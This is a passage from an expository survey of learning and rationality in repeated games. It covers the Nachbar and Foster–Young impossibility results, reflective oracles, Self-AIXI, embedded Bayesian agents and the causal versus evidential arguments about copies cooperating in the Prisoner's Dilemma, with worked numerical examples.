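1. Take any conventional strategy for Row that doesn't randomise. The strategy that always shows the opposite side is a trivial variant, so it is conventional for Column.
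2. By the prediction requirement, Row would learn to predict the play if Column used this opposite strategy. She would then expect to lose 1 every round, although she could average 0 by tossing her coin.
3. Row's original strategy therefore isn't a best reply to her beliefs.
4. A randomising strategy is a best reply only if every non-random strategy it might produce is one too. By the fifth property, at least one of those is conventional, and step 3 has ruled it out.

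In one of Nachbar's examples, the conventional strategies are "always heads", "always tails" and "toss the coin every round", and each player thinks all three are possible. None of them is a best reply, because a player who learns that her opponent always shows heads should respond to it. A natural best reply is to see what the opponent does in round 1 and then play as if she will keep doing it. Suppose Row, who wants to match, starts with heads, and Column, who wants to avoid matching, starts with tails. Row then switches to tails, Column stays with tails, and Row wins every round from then on. Column has seen one head followed by a long run of tails, and the only strategy on her list that could produce this is tossing a coin. She keeps losing because she thinks no other strategy would do better against a coin toss.

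Extending each player's prior to cover more strategies doesn't help. If the prior gives weight to every non-random strategy that a computer program could carry out, none of those strategies is even approximately a best reply in Matching Pennies. The prior itself causes the difficulty, because no program can list programs for all these strategies without including some that fail to produce a move.

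The theorem shows that caution, in the sense of taking a neutral range of strategies seriously, isn't enough to ensure that players will both predict each other and optimise. They can still do both, as they do in a Nash equilibrium. The prediction requirement is also stronger than convergence needs, since it covers every pair of conventional strategies and not just the pair the players choose. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Nachbar (2003) extended the result to a more general conflict between learnability, consistency and a diversity condition on beliefs.

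### Opponents with unknown payoffs

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumption about the players' priors. They start from a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, such as Matching Pennies, in which every equilibrium uses every move with positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by an independent random amount drawn from a continuous distribution between −λ/2 and λ/2. The players then repeat the shifted game forever, each knowing her own payoffs but not the other's.

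The players are perfectly rational, can have any discount factors below 1, and learn only from the moves they see. A player "learns to predict" if the average squared error in her forecasts for the next round shrinks to zero, so she can still make occasional mistakes. If λ is small enough, then for almost every draw of the payoffs, with probability 1, at least one player never learns to predict the other and play doesn't come close to a Nash equilibrium.

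The argument is easiest to follow if players care only about the present round:

1. If Row is certain to show heads and Column predicts this, Column shows tails. If Row predicts that in turn, she shows tails instead. Two good predictors therefore can't both make definite choices.
2. At least one of them must be randomising. A rational player randomises only if her two moves are worth exactly the same to her.
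3. Suppose that player expects heads with probability 0.127. Her moves are worth the same only if her payoffs satisfy one particular equation.
4. She could have formed only finitely many predictions by this round, and her payoffs come from a continuous range. The probability that they satisfy any of these equations is zero.

The proof is longer for patient players, because they could use predictable strategies that reward or punish each other. Foster and Young show that good predictions would force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row, which again happens only for a set of payoffs with probability zero.

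They extend the result to any finite game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, if the shifts follow a bell curve. The conclusion is weaker there, because they show only that failure has a positive probability. A bell curve has no upper limit, so there is a small chance that the shifts are large enough to turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a game like Matching Pennies.

The result depends on exact rationality. A player who ignored tiny gains could randomise when her moves were worth nearly the same, and the proof would no longer apply. The players' average behaviour may also look like an equilibrium to an observer. In Matching Pennies, if each player forecasts the other's next move from how often the other has shown heads so far, and then plays her best reply, the long-run frequencies approach one-half, even though neither player is randomising or sees the pattern in the other's moves.

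### Reflective oracles

Both impossibility results involve a player whose opponent does the opposite of what she predicts. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) deals with such opponents by letting some predictions be random. The oracle in the procrastination paradox worked this way.

A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "does program M output 1 with probability greater than p?", where M may randomise and may consult the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may randomise between the two answers with any probabilities.

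Suppose a program queries an oracle about whether it will cooperate with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite of what the oracle returns. Let x be the probability that the oracle returns yes, so the program cooperates with probability 1 − x.

- If 1 − x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to say yes, so x would be 1. The program would then never cooperate, which is a contradiction.
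- If 1 − x were below 1/2, the oracle would have to say no, so x would be 0. The program would then always cooperate, which is also a contradiction.
- So 1 − x is exactly 1/2. The oracle says yes half the time, and the program cooperates half the time.

If the program queried the oracle about a probability of 0.3 instead, the oracle would answer yes 70% of the time and the program would cooperate 30% of the time. A consistent answer exists because the program gets its randomness from the oracle, whereas Askell's contrary Bob was deterministic, so no forecast about him could be right. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can answer all such questions consistently.

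An agent can use the oracle to choose a move without running its opponent. With the payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Row writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½ × (value of defecting − value of cooperating + 1).

Row asks whether this probability is above 1/2, and defects if it is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is better by 1/3 on this scale whatever Column does, so the probability is 2/3 and Row defects. Column defects for the same reason. In Matching Pennies, the only consistent oracle makes both players choose at random.

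Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the choices of such agents always form a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game results from some reflective oracle. The agents know each other's source code, but this doesn't lead them to cooperate, because each compares its two moves while holding the other player's move fixed. When a game has several equilibria, the oracle's answers determine which one the agents play.

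### Oracle players with a grain of truth

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to build a set of strategies that contains its own best replies. The construction has four steps:

1. List every program that may consult a given reflective oracle, and give each a positive prior probability, for instance one that is higher for shorter programs. If a program might never produce an output, the oracle fills in the missing probability.
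2. A Bayesian predictor that averages over this list and updates on what it sees is itself a program that consults the oracle, so it is on the list.
3. To choose between two moves, a player asks the oracle which is worth more under her predictions. If they are worth the same, the oracle may answer at random. Her optimal strategy is therefore on the list too.
4. An opponent who reasons in the same way is also on the list, so the player's prior contains a grain of truth.

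Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then implies that the players approach a Nash equilibrium if they are all Bayesians of this kind and know which game they are repeating.

Nachbar's theorem doesn't apply to the set because the set lacks his fifth property. Some of its strategies randomise only where the oracle does, and the non-random versions of these strategies are usually too hard to compute even with the oracle. Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule out the set either, because such programs can compute only countably many payoffs, and payoffs drawn from a continuous range almost never belong to a countable set.

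A grain of truth isn't enough when the players also have to learn what game they are in. Suppose Row and Column don't know that they are playing Matching Pennies. Row repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails because she is convinced that departing from it would give her the worst payoff forever. Column is equally convinced that she must always show heads. Row wins two-thirds of the rounds and Column wins the rest, so both do well enough not to risk a change. Row would win every round if she always showed heads, but she never tries this and so never discovers the truth, even though her prior gives it some probability.

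Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling. A player picks one of her hypotheses at random, weighted by their current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. She therefore sometimes tries moves that she would reject if she averaged over all of them. If all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches 1 in any game that a program with the oracle can compute. They may still be wrong about situations that never arise. The result doesn't guarantee cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, because permanent defection is also an equilibrium. According to Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the outcome depends on the players' priors and on chance.

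No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that one is limit computable, meaning a program can output a series of guesses that get arbitrarily close to the right answer, though it can never compute how close they are. Their algorithm works through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, it has tentative answers to the first k questions, each a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those questions for k steps to check for contradictions, and backtracks if it can't extend its answers to the next stage. At stage 10 there are already about 10³⁰ possible tables of answers, so the algorithm proves that an approximation exists but is impractical for making predictions.

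Wyeth and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, extend this approach by describing a class of limit-computable strategies with a grain of truth for every computable game, including strategies that approach equilibrium when the players don't know the game. They find it surprising that Bayesian players end up randomising, since nothing in Bayesian reasoning requires it. They also question the assumption that all players share one oracle. Players with different oracles might not agree on how to break ties, and the equilibrium in Matching Pennies depends entirely on how they break them.

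### Planning one step ahead

An agent can also use a learned model of its own behaviour to reduce the planning it has to do. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, has a prior over all computable environments and considers every possible sequence of its own future actions. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, considers only its next action and predicts the ones after it. As *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) explains, it makes these predictions with a weighted mixture of possible policies, giving more weight to those that have predicted its actions well.

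This can eventually lead to full planning. The agent picks the best next action given how it expects to continue. Its self-model then learns to predict these better choices, so it then picks the best action given a better continuation. If the self-model eventually becomes correct in every possible situation, no single change of action can improve on the agent's policy. With discounting, as in the repeated game, no series of changes can either.

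The self-model has to be correct even in situations that the agent never reaches. Suppose Column's program cooperates only if Row cooperated in both of the last two rounds, and δ = 0.9. Row has been defecting, and her self-model predicts that she will always defect from the next round on. She values her options as follows:

| Row's last two moves | Cooperating now | Defecting now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect, defect | 9 | 10 |
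| Defect, cooperate | 10.8 | 10 |
| Cooperate, cooperate | 12.8 | 12 |

Row is in the first situation, so she defects. Because her self-model predicted this correctly, she learns nothing new. But the other two rows of the table show that it is wrong about what she would do if she had just cooperated. With a correct self-model, she would expect to keep cooperating, which makes cooperating now worth 16.2. She stays at 10 because she wrongly expects that she would stop.

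Catt and colleagues' proof that Self-AIXI becomes optimal therefore needs an extra assumption about how sensibly the self-model behaves away from the agent's actual path. Meulemans and colleagues found that Solomonoff mixtures, which give more weight to policies with shorter programs, can violate this assumption. Which programs are short depends on the choice of universal machine, which plays the role of a programming language. With a badly chosen machine, Self-AIXI can fail, and so can any agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. In the example, Row could avoid the trap by planning three steps ahead, but Column's program could then require a longer record of cooperation.

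*A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also criticises the original proof for making unjustified assumptions, and proposes a version of Self-AIXI that acts at random with a small probability ε. If ε = 0.1 in the example and half of Row's random moves are to cooperate, she cooperates by accident about once in 20 rounds. This puts her in the second situation, where she chooses to cooperate again, and her self-model can learn from this. The proof that the modified agent becomes optimal to within ε in the long run doesn't need the disputed assumptions. The agent can't do better because it never stops making random moves.

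### Predicting actions and observations together

Self-AIXI uses separate models for its own actions and for its environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter had instead suggested treating the agent's actions as random variables and predicting them together with everything else. Wyeth and Hutter showed in 2025 that a version of AIXI built this way can fail.

A small example shows how joint prediction can go wrong. Suppose Row always defects, and Column cooperates 80% of the time whatever Row does. Row considers two hypotheses equally likely:

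| Hypothesis | Row's moves | Column's moves |
|---|---|---|
| A | Cooperates half the time | Cooperates 80% of the time |
| B | Always defects | Cooperates half the time |

Column cooperates in eight of the first ten rounds, which favours hypothesis A by about 7 to 1. But Row defects in all ten, which favours B by 1,024 to 1. Overall, B is about 149 times as likely as A, so Row now expects Column to cooperate only half the time. If Row had treated her own moves as background rather than evidence, she would have come to favour A, which is right about Column.

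Row's beliefs about what would happen if she cooperated are also wrong. Under B she never cooperates, so if she supposes that she does, only A is left, and she expects Column to cooperate 80% of the time. Cooperating therefore seems to her to make Column more cooperative, although Column's behaviour does not depend on hers.

Row's prediction of Column would be corrected if her hypotheses included the true one, that Row always defects and Column cooperates 80% of the time. But in general, Row's moves result from a calculation that uses her own predictions, so the true hypothesis must also describe that calculation. This is the grain-of-truth problem again, but here the agent must also predict itself. A Solomonoff prior over ordinary programs can't solve it, because no ordinary program can compute what an agent with such a prior will do.

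Meulemans and colleagues solve the grain of truth problem with a reflective universal inductor, which applies the idea of a reflective oracle to predictions about whole universes. Each hypothesis describes a universe that contains the agent, its environment and any other agents. The prior covers all computable universes and favours simple ones, and it is broad enough to include universes with agents that predict in the same way. The agent therefore gives some probability to the truth about itself and the others, and its predictions of actions and observations converge to the truth.

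The agent's beliefs about actions it never takes needn't converge and still depend on the prior, for the same reason that Kalai and Lehrer's players can remain wrong about responses they never provoke. If the prior favours simple universes, an agent's own action can be evidence about what similar agents will do, because a universe takes less code to describe when two agents in it share a program.

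## When one's own choice is evidence about others

An agent's action is the strongest evidence about what another agent will do when the other is an exact copy. Suppose Row is a program that doesn't randomise, and she has conclusive proof that Column is the same program with the same inputs. They play the Prisoner's Dilemma once, and neither sees the other's move. Column will do whatever Row does, so Row will get 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects.

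Here Row's and Column's moves match only because the same reasoning produces both. Nothing Row does affects Column's move, whereas in a program game Column's program could read Row's and react to it.

### The causal and evidential answers

Causal decision theory values an action by what it would cause. Row's move has no effect on Column's, so if Column cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p to Row and defecting is worth 1 + 2p, and she should defect. This is the dominance argument, which classical game theory applies even to players who are copies of each other.

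Evidential decision theory values an action by how good it would be to learn that one had done it. Let x be the probability that Column cooperates given that Row does, and let y be the probability that Column cooperates given that Row defects. Cooperating is then worth 2x and defecting 1 + 2y, so Row should cooperate when

x − y > 1/2.

For an exact copy, x is 1 and y is 0. A causal decision theorist can accept both figures but thinks Row should ignore the difference between them, because her move is evidence about what Column does but can't change it.

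In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis, who took the causal side, argued that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a predictor who is usually right offers you two boxes, and you may take both or only the opaque one. The clear box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Column's move takes the place of the prediction. Defecting adds 1 to Row's payoff whatever Column does, just as taking the clear box adds $1,000, and Column's cooperation adds 2, like the million.

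An evidential Row can cooperate even if Column isn't an exact copy of Row. If Column makes the same move as Row with probability s, whichever move that is, then x is s and y is 1 − s, and Row cooperates when s is above 3/4. With Newcomb's amounts, s only has to be above 0.5005, because the million is so much larger than the thousand.

### Dependency equilibria

The Nash equilibrium has the causal answer built in. In their paper *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn and Radzvilas point out that game theorists take the causal independence of the players' choices to imply evidential independence. If no player's choice affects another's, each player is supposed to regard her own choice as no evidence about the others'.

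*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) aims to show that cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational. Its equilibrium is a joint probability distribution over the players' moves. Each player calculates the expected payoff of a move using the probabilities of the others' moves conditional on her making it. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every move with positive probability has an expected payoff at least as high as that of any other move available to the same player.

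If a move has probability 0, the distribution doesn't determine what the others do given that move. Suppose both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. However small ε is, a player who defects can be sure that the other defects too, so cooperating is worth 2 and defecting is worth 1. Spohn's definition keeps these conditional probabilities as ε goes to zero, so it is an equilibrium for both players to cooperate with certainty. Mutual defection with independent moves is also an equilibrium.

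Other dependency equilibria lie in between:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| **Row defects** | 1/8 | 3/8 |

Given that Row cooperates, Column cooperates with probability 3/4, so Row's expected payoff is 1.5. Given that Row defects, Column cooperates with probability 1/4, and Row's expected payoff is again 1.5. The two moves are therefore equally good for Row, and the same is true for Column.

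Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium also allows correlated moves, but it can't produce cooperation here. In it, a device privately recommends a move to each player. A player who considers disobeying assumes that the other will still obey, so she gains 1 by defecting whenever the device recommends cooperating.

Spohn reached his view without adopting evidential decision theory. In a longer treatment of dependency equilibria, he calls himself "a fervent defender of the two-box solution" to Newcomb's problem, which is the causal answer. He argues that causal links between the players' decision processes can explain the dependence between their moves. Even if he is right, any joint distribution that passes the test counts as a dependency equilibrium, and the definition gives Row no basis for deciding whether to believe the one in which Column always matches her or the one in which their moves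 are independent.

### Beliefs about a universe that contains oneself

Meulemans and colleagues derive the dependence from what an agent has learned. Their embedded Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to possible universes, each of which specifies how the agent acts and how everything else responds. The agent updates on its own actions just as it does on its observations.

Suppose Row thinks two universes equally likely. In both, the players choose independently of each other.

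| | Universe 1 | Universe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 90% | 10% |
| Column cooperates | 90% | 10% |

If Row supposes that she cooperates, Bayes' rule raises the probability of universe 1 from 50% to 90%. Column then cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If Row supposes that she defects, that probability is 0.18. Cooperating is worth 1.64 to her and defecting 1.36, so she cooperates. If she had updated only on Column's behaviour, she would have expected Column to cooperate half the time in either case, which would have made cooperating worth 1 and defecting 2.

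Row's beliefs are coupled, meaning that information about her own policy is also information about the rest of the world. Beliefs are decoupled if the probability of each universe equals the probability of the agent's policy in it times the probability of its environment. Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling within a universe by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that product. In universe 1 this is the logarithm of 0.5/(0.5 × 0.5), or one bit. An agent with decoupled beliefs behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian player. If all players in a repeated game have decoupled beliefs with a grain of truth, they approach a Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

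An embedded best response is the policy with the highest expected value when the agent predicts the consequences of each action by conditioning on it, as Row did. The agent must be able to make this prediction for every action after every history, so Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible sequence of actions and observations a probability above zero.

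Coupled beliefs can also improve predictions. Suppose Row's policy is one of 1,000 equally likely ones, and she assigns probability 0.3 to Column being a copy. If Column is a copy, Row's total prediction error over the game, in the logarithmic measure used for Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, is at most about 12 bits. The limit is about 20 bits for an agent who learned about the two players separately. These are only upper limits, and coupling raises the limit when the players are less alike than the agent expected. But coupling never makes predictions worse on average over the universes the agent thinks possible.

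A causal decision theorist can accept this benefit too. She can use Column's past moves to judge whether she and Column are copies, and predict Column well, while refusing to treat the move she is now considering as evidence of what Column will do.

### Subjective and embedded equilibria

In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each player's policy is an embedded best response to her own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what happens, though they may be wrong about actions nobody takes. In the approximate version, the predictions may be off by up to ε, but each policy must still be an exact best response.

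Meulemans and colleagues prove that embedded agents reach the approximate version under these conditions:

- The game repeats forever, and the players see every past move and know their own payoffs.
- Each player uses an embedded best response.
- Each player's beliefs contain both a grain of truth about the universe, including herself, and a grain of uncertainty.

Then, for any ε above zero, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the players' policies and beliefs form such an equilibrium for the rest of the game. This holds because the players already make best responses, so only their predictions have to improve. A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that improvement for any Bayesian whose prior has a grain of truth.

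A subjective equilibrium leaves open whether the players are right to respond as they do. Judging that requires a shared account of what the others would do if a player took an action she never takes. An embedded equilibrium provides one through a commonly known "dependency distribution" over possible universes. The others' real policies determine the prediction for actions a player sometimes takes, and the dependency distribution determines it for actions she never takes. Mutual cooperation between copies is an embedded equilibrium if, under the dependency distribution, a copy who defected would find the other defecting too. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium, with a distribution in which the others don't change their behavior when one player deviates.

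This definition is stricter than Spohn's in one respect: the other player's real policy determines the prediction for any action a player sometimes takes. If Row defected at random even 1% of the time, she would see that defecting always gains her 1, because the players randomise independently. The only embedded equilibria of the single Prisoner's Dilemma are therefore certain cooperation by both players and certain defection by both. The equilibrium in which each move was worth 1.5 exists under this definition only if the players also receive correlated private signals.

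If all the players in a repeated game start from the same beliefs, their behaviour comes arbitrarily close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. Players with different beliefs may settle on behaviour that no embedded equilibrium produces, because no single dependency distribution would justify what all of them do. In Kalai and Lehrer's setting, by contrast, for every subjective equilibrium there is a Nash equilibrium that produces the same observable behaviour.

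A further theorem covers general environments, in which players may observe different things and have to learn their own payoffs. With a grain of truth and a grain of uncertainty, embedded agents approach a correlated version of the subjective equilibrium, in which each player's private history serves as the device's recommendation.

### Copies who have to find out that they are copies

Meulemans and colleagues show how such beliefs can lead to cooperation, using a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player cares only about the present round, so threats and reputation have no effect. Row and Column run the same program, with a fixed rule for breaking ties, but neither knows this at the start. Each believes her own policy was drawn from a long list of deterministic policies. She assigns probability α to the other player being a copy of her, and otherwise takes the other's policy to be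 an independent draw from the same list.

Because the players really are copies, they make the same move in every round. Let m be the prior chance that a policy drawn from the list would have made the moves seen so far. The calculation is as follows:

1. If the players are copies, one draw has to fit the history, which has probability m. If they aren't, two independent draws have to fit it, which has probability m².
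2. The odds that the other player is a copy are therefore α to (1 − α)m.
3. If she is a copy, she will match Row's next move. If she isn't, Row's move is no evidence about hers. The gap between x and y therefore equals the probability that she is a copy.
4. Row cooperates when that probability is above 1/2, which means α > (1 − α)m, or

α > m/(1 + m).

Suppose α = 0.3, half the policies on the list defect in the first round, and 40% defect in both of the first two rounds. Suppose also that a quarter of the policies that fit so far switch to cooperation in round 3.

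| Round | m | m/(1 + m) | Probability of a copy | Both players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | defect |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.46 | defect |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.52 | cooperate |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 | cooperate |

Since m can never rise, they cooperate in every later round too. The list includes policies that defect for a while and then cooperate forever, so each player's prior contains a grain of truth, and the convergence theorem applies.

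The outcome is different if many policies on the list always defect. If they make up half the list, m never falls below 0.5, and α would have to be above 1/3 for the copies to cooperate. With α = 0.3, the same two copies defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Row loses little if she is wrong about Column. Suppose Column is a different program that always defects. Row cooperates in round 3 and gets 0. A copy would have cooperated too, so she knows that Column isn't a copy and defects from then on. Her mistake lowers her total payoff by 1. If the game were played only once, she would have no chance to learn from it.

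The example is less convincing about how Row comes to believe that Column is a copy. Two unrelated programs would also match in the first two rounds if each had worked out that defecting was better. Row counts these matches as evidence of a copy only because half the policies on her list would have cooperated at the start. If she thought a non-copy would probably be another rational defector, m would stay near 1, and an α of 0.3 would never be enough.

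### Beliefs about actions one never takes

After a thousand rounds of cooperation, Row has strong evidence that Column will cooperate if she does. Her reason for cooperating also depends on what Column would do if she defected, and the rounds in which she cooperates provide no new evidence about that. In the example, the two early defections provide a little evidence, but her belief about how Column would respond if she defected in round 1,001 still comes mainly from her prior.

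The same behaviour can result from a plainly false belief. Meulemans and colleagues describe an ordinary Bayesian player who gives probability α to living in an environment that copies her moves. She thinks that cooperating would cause Column to cooperate. If her list of other policies is the same as the embedded agent's, she has the same threshold and starts cooperating in the same round, and nothing she sees afterwards contradicts her belief.

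The problem becomes severe in general environments, where Meulemans and colleagues prove that any combination of deterministic policies forms a subjective embedded equilibrium under suitable beliefs. Suppose Row always cooperates and Column always defects, so Row gets 0 in every round. If Row doesn't know her payoffs in advance, she may believe that any departure from her policy would also bring her 0 forever. Cooperating is then a best response, and since she never departs, she never finds out she is wrong. The same result holds for ordinary Bayesian players and subjective Nash equilibria. It doesn't extend to players who know their payoffs, because Row would then know that defecting always brings her at least 1.

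Coupled beliefs may make such traps worse. An ordinary player can fear that a particular action will have terrible consequences, but an embedded agent can also take her own departure from her policy as a sign that she lives in a bad universe. Meulemans and colleagues suggest more active exploration, for instance with the Thompson sampling that Leike and colleagues used, but note that random exploration can lead an agent to disable itself. They haven't yet proved that exploring agents would reach an embedded equilibrium in general environments.

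Exploration would face a further difficulty if the players were copies. Suppose Row tests her belief by tossing a coin and defecting if it lands heads. Column tosses her own coin, and if it lands tails, she may cooperate while Row defects. That outcome would show that a random defection doesn't make Column defect, which a causal decision theorist would have expected anyway. Row still wouldn't know what Column would do if Row defected after deliberating, because Column would then have gone through the same deliberation. To observe that, Row would have to conclude that defecting was best, which she won't do as long as she believes Column would match her.

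### The causal theorist's objection

Suppose both copies cooperate and get 2 each. A causal decision theorist points out that Row could not influence Column's move, so she gave up a payoff of 3 by cooperating. A friend who could see Column's move before Row chose would have told her to defect, whatever that move was. An evidential decision theorist replies that no copy ever gets the 3, since copies get 1 each if they reason causally and 2 each if they reason evidentially.

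The causal theorist replies that the extra payoff goes to agents who reason in a certain way, but that this doesn't show cooperating is the better act for an agent who can't influence her partner's move. McClennen's critics said the same about the resolute chooser who drinks the toxin, and Binmore said it about Gauthier's constrained maximiser.

Meulemans and colleagues accept the causal theory for an agent outside the system it models. Causal theorists predict an action's effects by treating the action as an intervention, cut off from its usual causes. Meulemans and colleagues argue that when the agent is part of the universe, its deliberation is one more process inside it and nothing intervenes from outside, so cutting the action off from its causes would only discard information. This is a good argument about prediction, because "if I cooperate, my copy will too" is true. But a causal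 theorist can accept that prediction and still deny that it is a reason to cooperate.

Other arguments test whether each theory gives consistent advice over time. According to Meulemans and colleagues, Arif Ahmed, a philosopher who defends the evidential theory, has constructed cases in which causal reasoners make dynamically inconsistent choices. The copy's dilemma can show how this happens. Before someone copies her program, a causal Row would commit it to cooperate, because this would cause both copies to cooperate and get 2 each. Once the copies exist and are free to choose, each defects. Like Strotz's consumer, Row wants to bind her later selves.

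Evidential reasoners have a similar problem. If they can see into Newcomb's opaque box before they choose, they take both boxes whatever they see, because the contents are no longer in doubt. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty. They would therefore pay not to look, even though looking could only give them accurate information. Neither theory avoids every conflict between an agent's earlier and later preferences.

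The two theories agree about someone designing a program before anyone copies it. The designer's choice causes both moves, so even a causal decision theorist should write a program that cooperates with its copies. The theories disagree only about what the finished program should do if it can reconsider.

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, tries to make a program choose as its designer would. An agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer or another everywhere it runs, so it cooperates with a copy of itself. But if the procedure is deterministic, only one answer is possible, and nobody has given a satisfactory mathematical account of what would follow if it gave a different one. Embedded agents avoid this difficulty because they are uncertain which program they are running. When Row considers defecting, she gives more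 weight to universes in which her program defects, so she doesn't have to imagine a known program giving an impossible result.

### Can a deliberating agent predict her own act?

This solution requires Row to assign a probability to her own action, which Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn say a deliberating agent can't do. Her figure of 0.82 came from the probabilities of her cooperating in each of the two universes. Since she considers the universes equally likely, those probabilities imply that she will cooperate with probability 1/2. If she can't hold that belief while deliberating, she can't hold her beliefs about the universes either.

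Besides the argument from betting, Wlodek Rabinowicz considers the argument that probabilities for one's own acts are pointless because they could play no part in choosing. He concludes that deliberation need not exclude self-prediction. James Joyce replied that such beliefs do no harm. They are also useful to the embedded agent. Her overall probability of cooperating doesn't appear in the values of 1.64 and 1.36, but without her probability of cooperating in each universe, she could infer nothing about Column from her move.

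Levi and Spohn have a stronger case about certainty. If Row were certain that she would cooperate, she couldn't use Bayes' rule to work out what to expect if she defected, because that would require dividing by zero. The grain of uncertainty rules this out, and the limit in Spohn's own equilibrium deals with the same problem. An embedded agent can therefore become increasingly confident about what she will do, but she must never be completely certain.

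Even if Levi and Spohn are wrong to reject probabilities for one's own acts, it doesn't follow that Row should cooperate. Joyce allows such probabilities but still defends causal decision theory, and Spohn defends cooperation without using them.

### Does simplicity favour copies?

The result in the repeated example depends on whether α is large enough. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses makes it large. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as much code to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, because the description can use the same program twice.

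The advantage is smaller than it looks. Suppose each policy takes 10 bits to describe, so there are 1,024 of them, and each extra bit halves a universe's prior probability. A universe with two copies of one policy is then 1,024 times as likely as a universe with one particular pair of different policies, but there are about 1,024 times as many pairs of different policies as pairs of copies. The two groups therefore have about the same total weight, so α is roughly 1/2. That would still be enough for the players to cooperate from the second round on, as long as some policies on the list cooperate in the first.

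The estimate also leaves out the extra bits needed to state that the second player is a copy. If this takes five bits more than stating that she has her own policy, the odds of a copy fall to 1 in 32, and α is about 0.03. Weighting by simplicity also gives more weight to policies such as "always defect". If that policy takes only three bits, it has an eighth of the weight on the list, so m never falls below 1/8. The players would then need an α above 1/9 to cooperate, and they would never do so.

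The number of bits a statement takes depends on the reference machine, the programming language used to measure length. Bennett (2026), in *No Selves, No Consciousness*, objects to the theory of Meulemans and colleagues for this reason. Changing the language changes which hypotheses are short, and therefore which ones the prior favours. Bennett proposes choosing the "weakest" rule that fits the evidence, meaning the one compatible with the most possible continuations, because a rule's weakness doesn't depend on how it is written.

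In his simulations, the weakest and the shortest rule differed in about 31% of tasks. When some unseen constraints were more likely than others, the shortest rule fell about 7.3 bits short of the best available choice on average, compared with about 0.2 bits for the weakest. The tasks didn't involve games or copies, so they don't provide an alternative value for α, but the results suggest that a short description is an unreliable guide to what will hold in new situations.

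Meulemans and colleagues partly answer Bennett's objection by proving that a simplicity prior is coupled for every choice of reference machine, and that the coupling can be arbitrarily strong for some policies and environments. Their first proof uses a specially constructed family of universes, and a more general version covers policies and environments built from shared subroutines. Neither result determines how strong the coupling will be in a particular game. The objection therefore does not refute the existence of coupled beliefs, but it undermines the claim that simplicity alone makes them strong enough for cooperation.

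For an AI system built on a trained model, the relevant prior comes from its training rather than from a count of bits. Such models predict their own actions along with what they observe, as embedded agents do. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that such agents consistently came to cooperate in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. They attribute this cooperation to the agents' inferences about how similar their partners are to them. These inferences may vary a lot between systems, since Kundu and colleagues found that language models differ widely in how they respond to signals of similarity.
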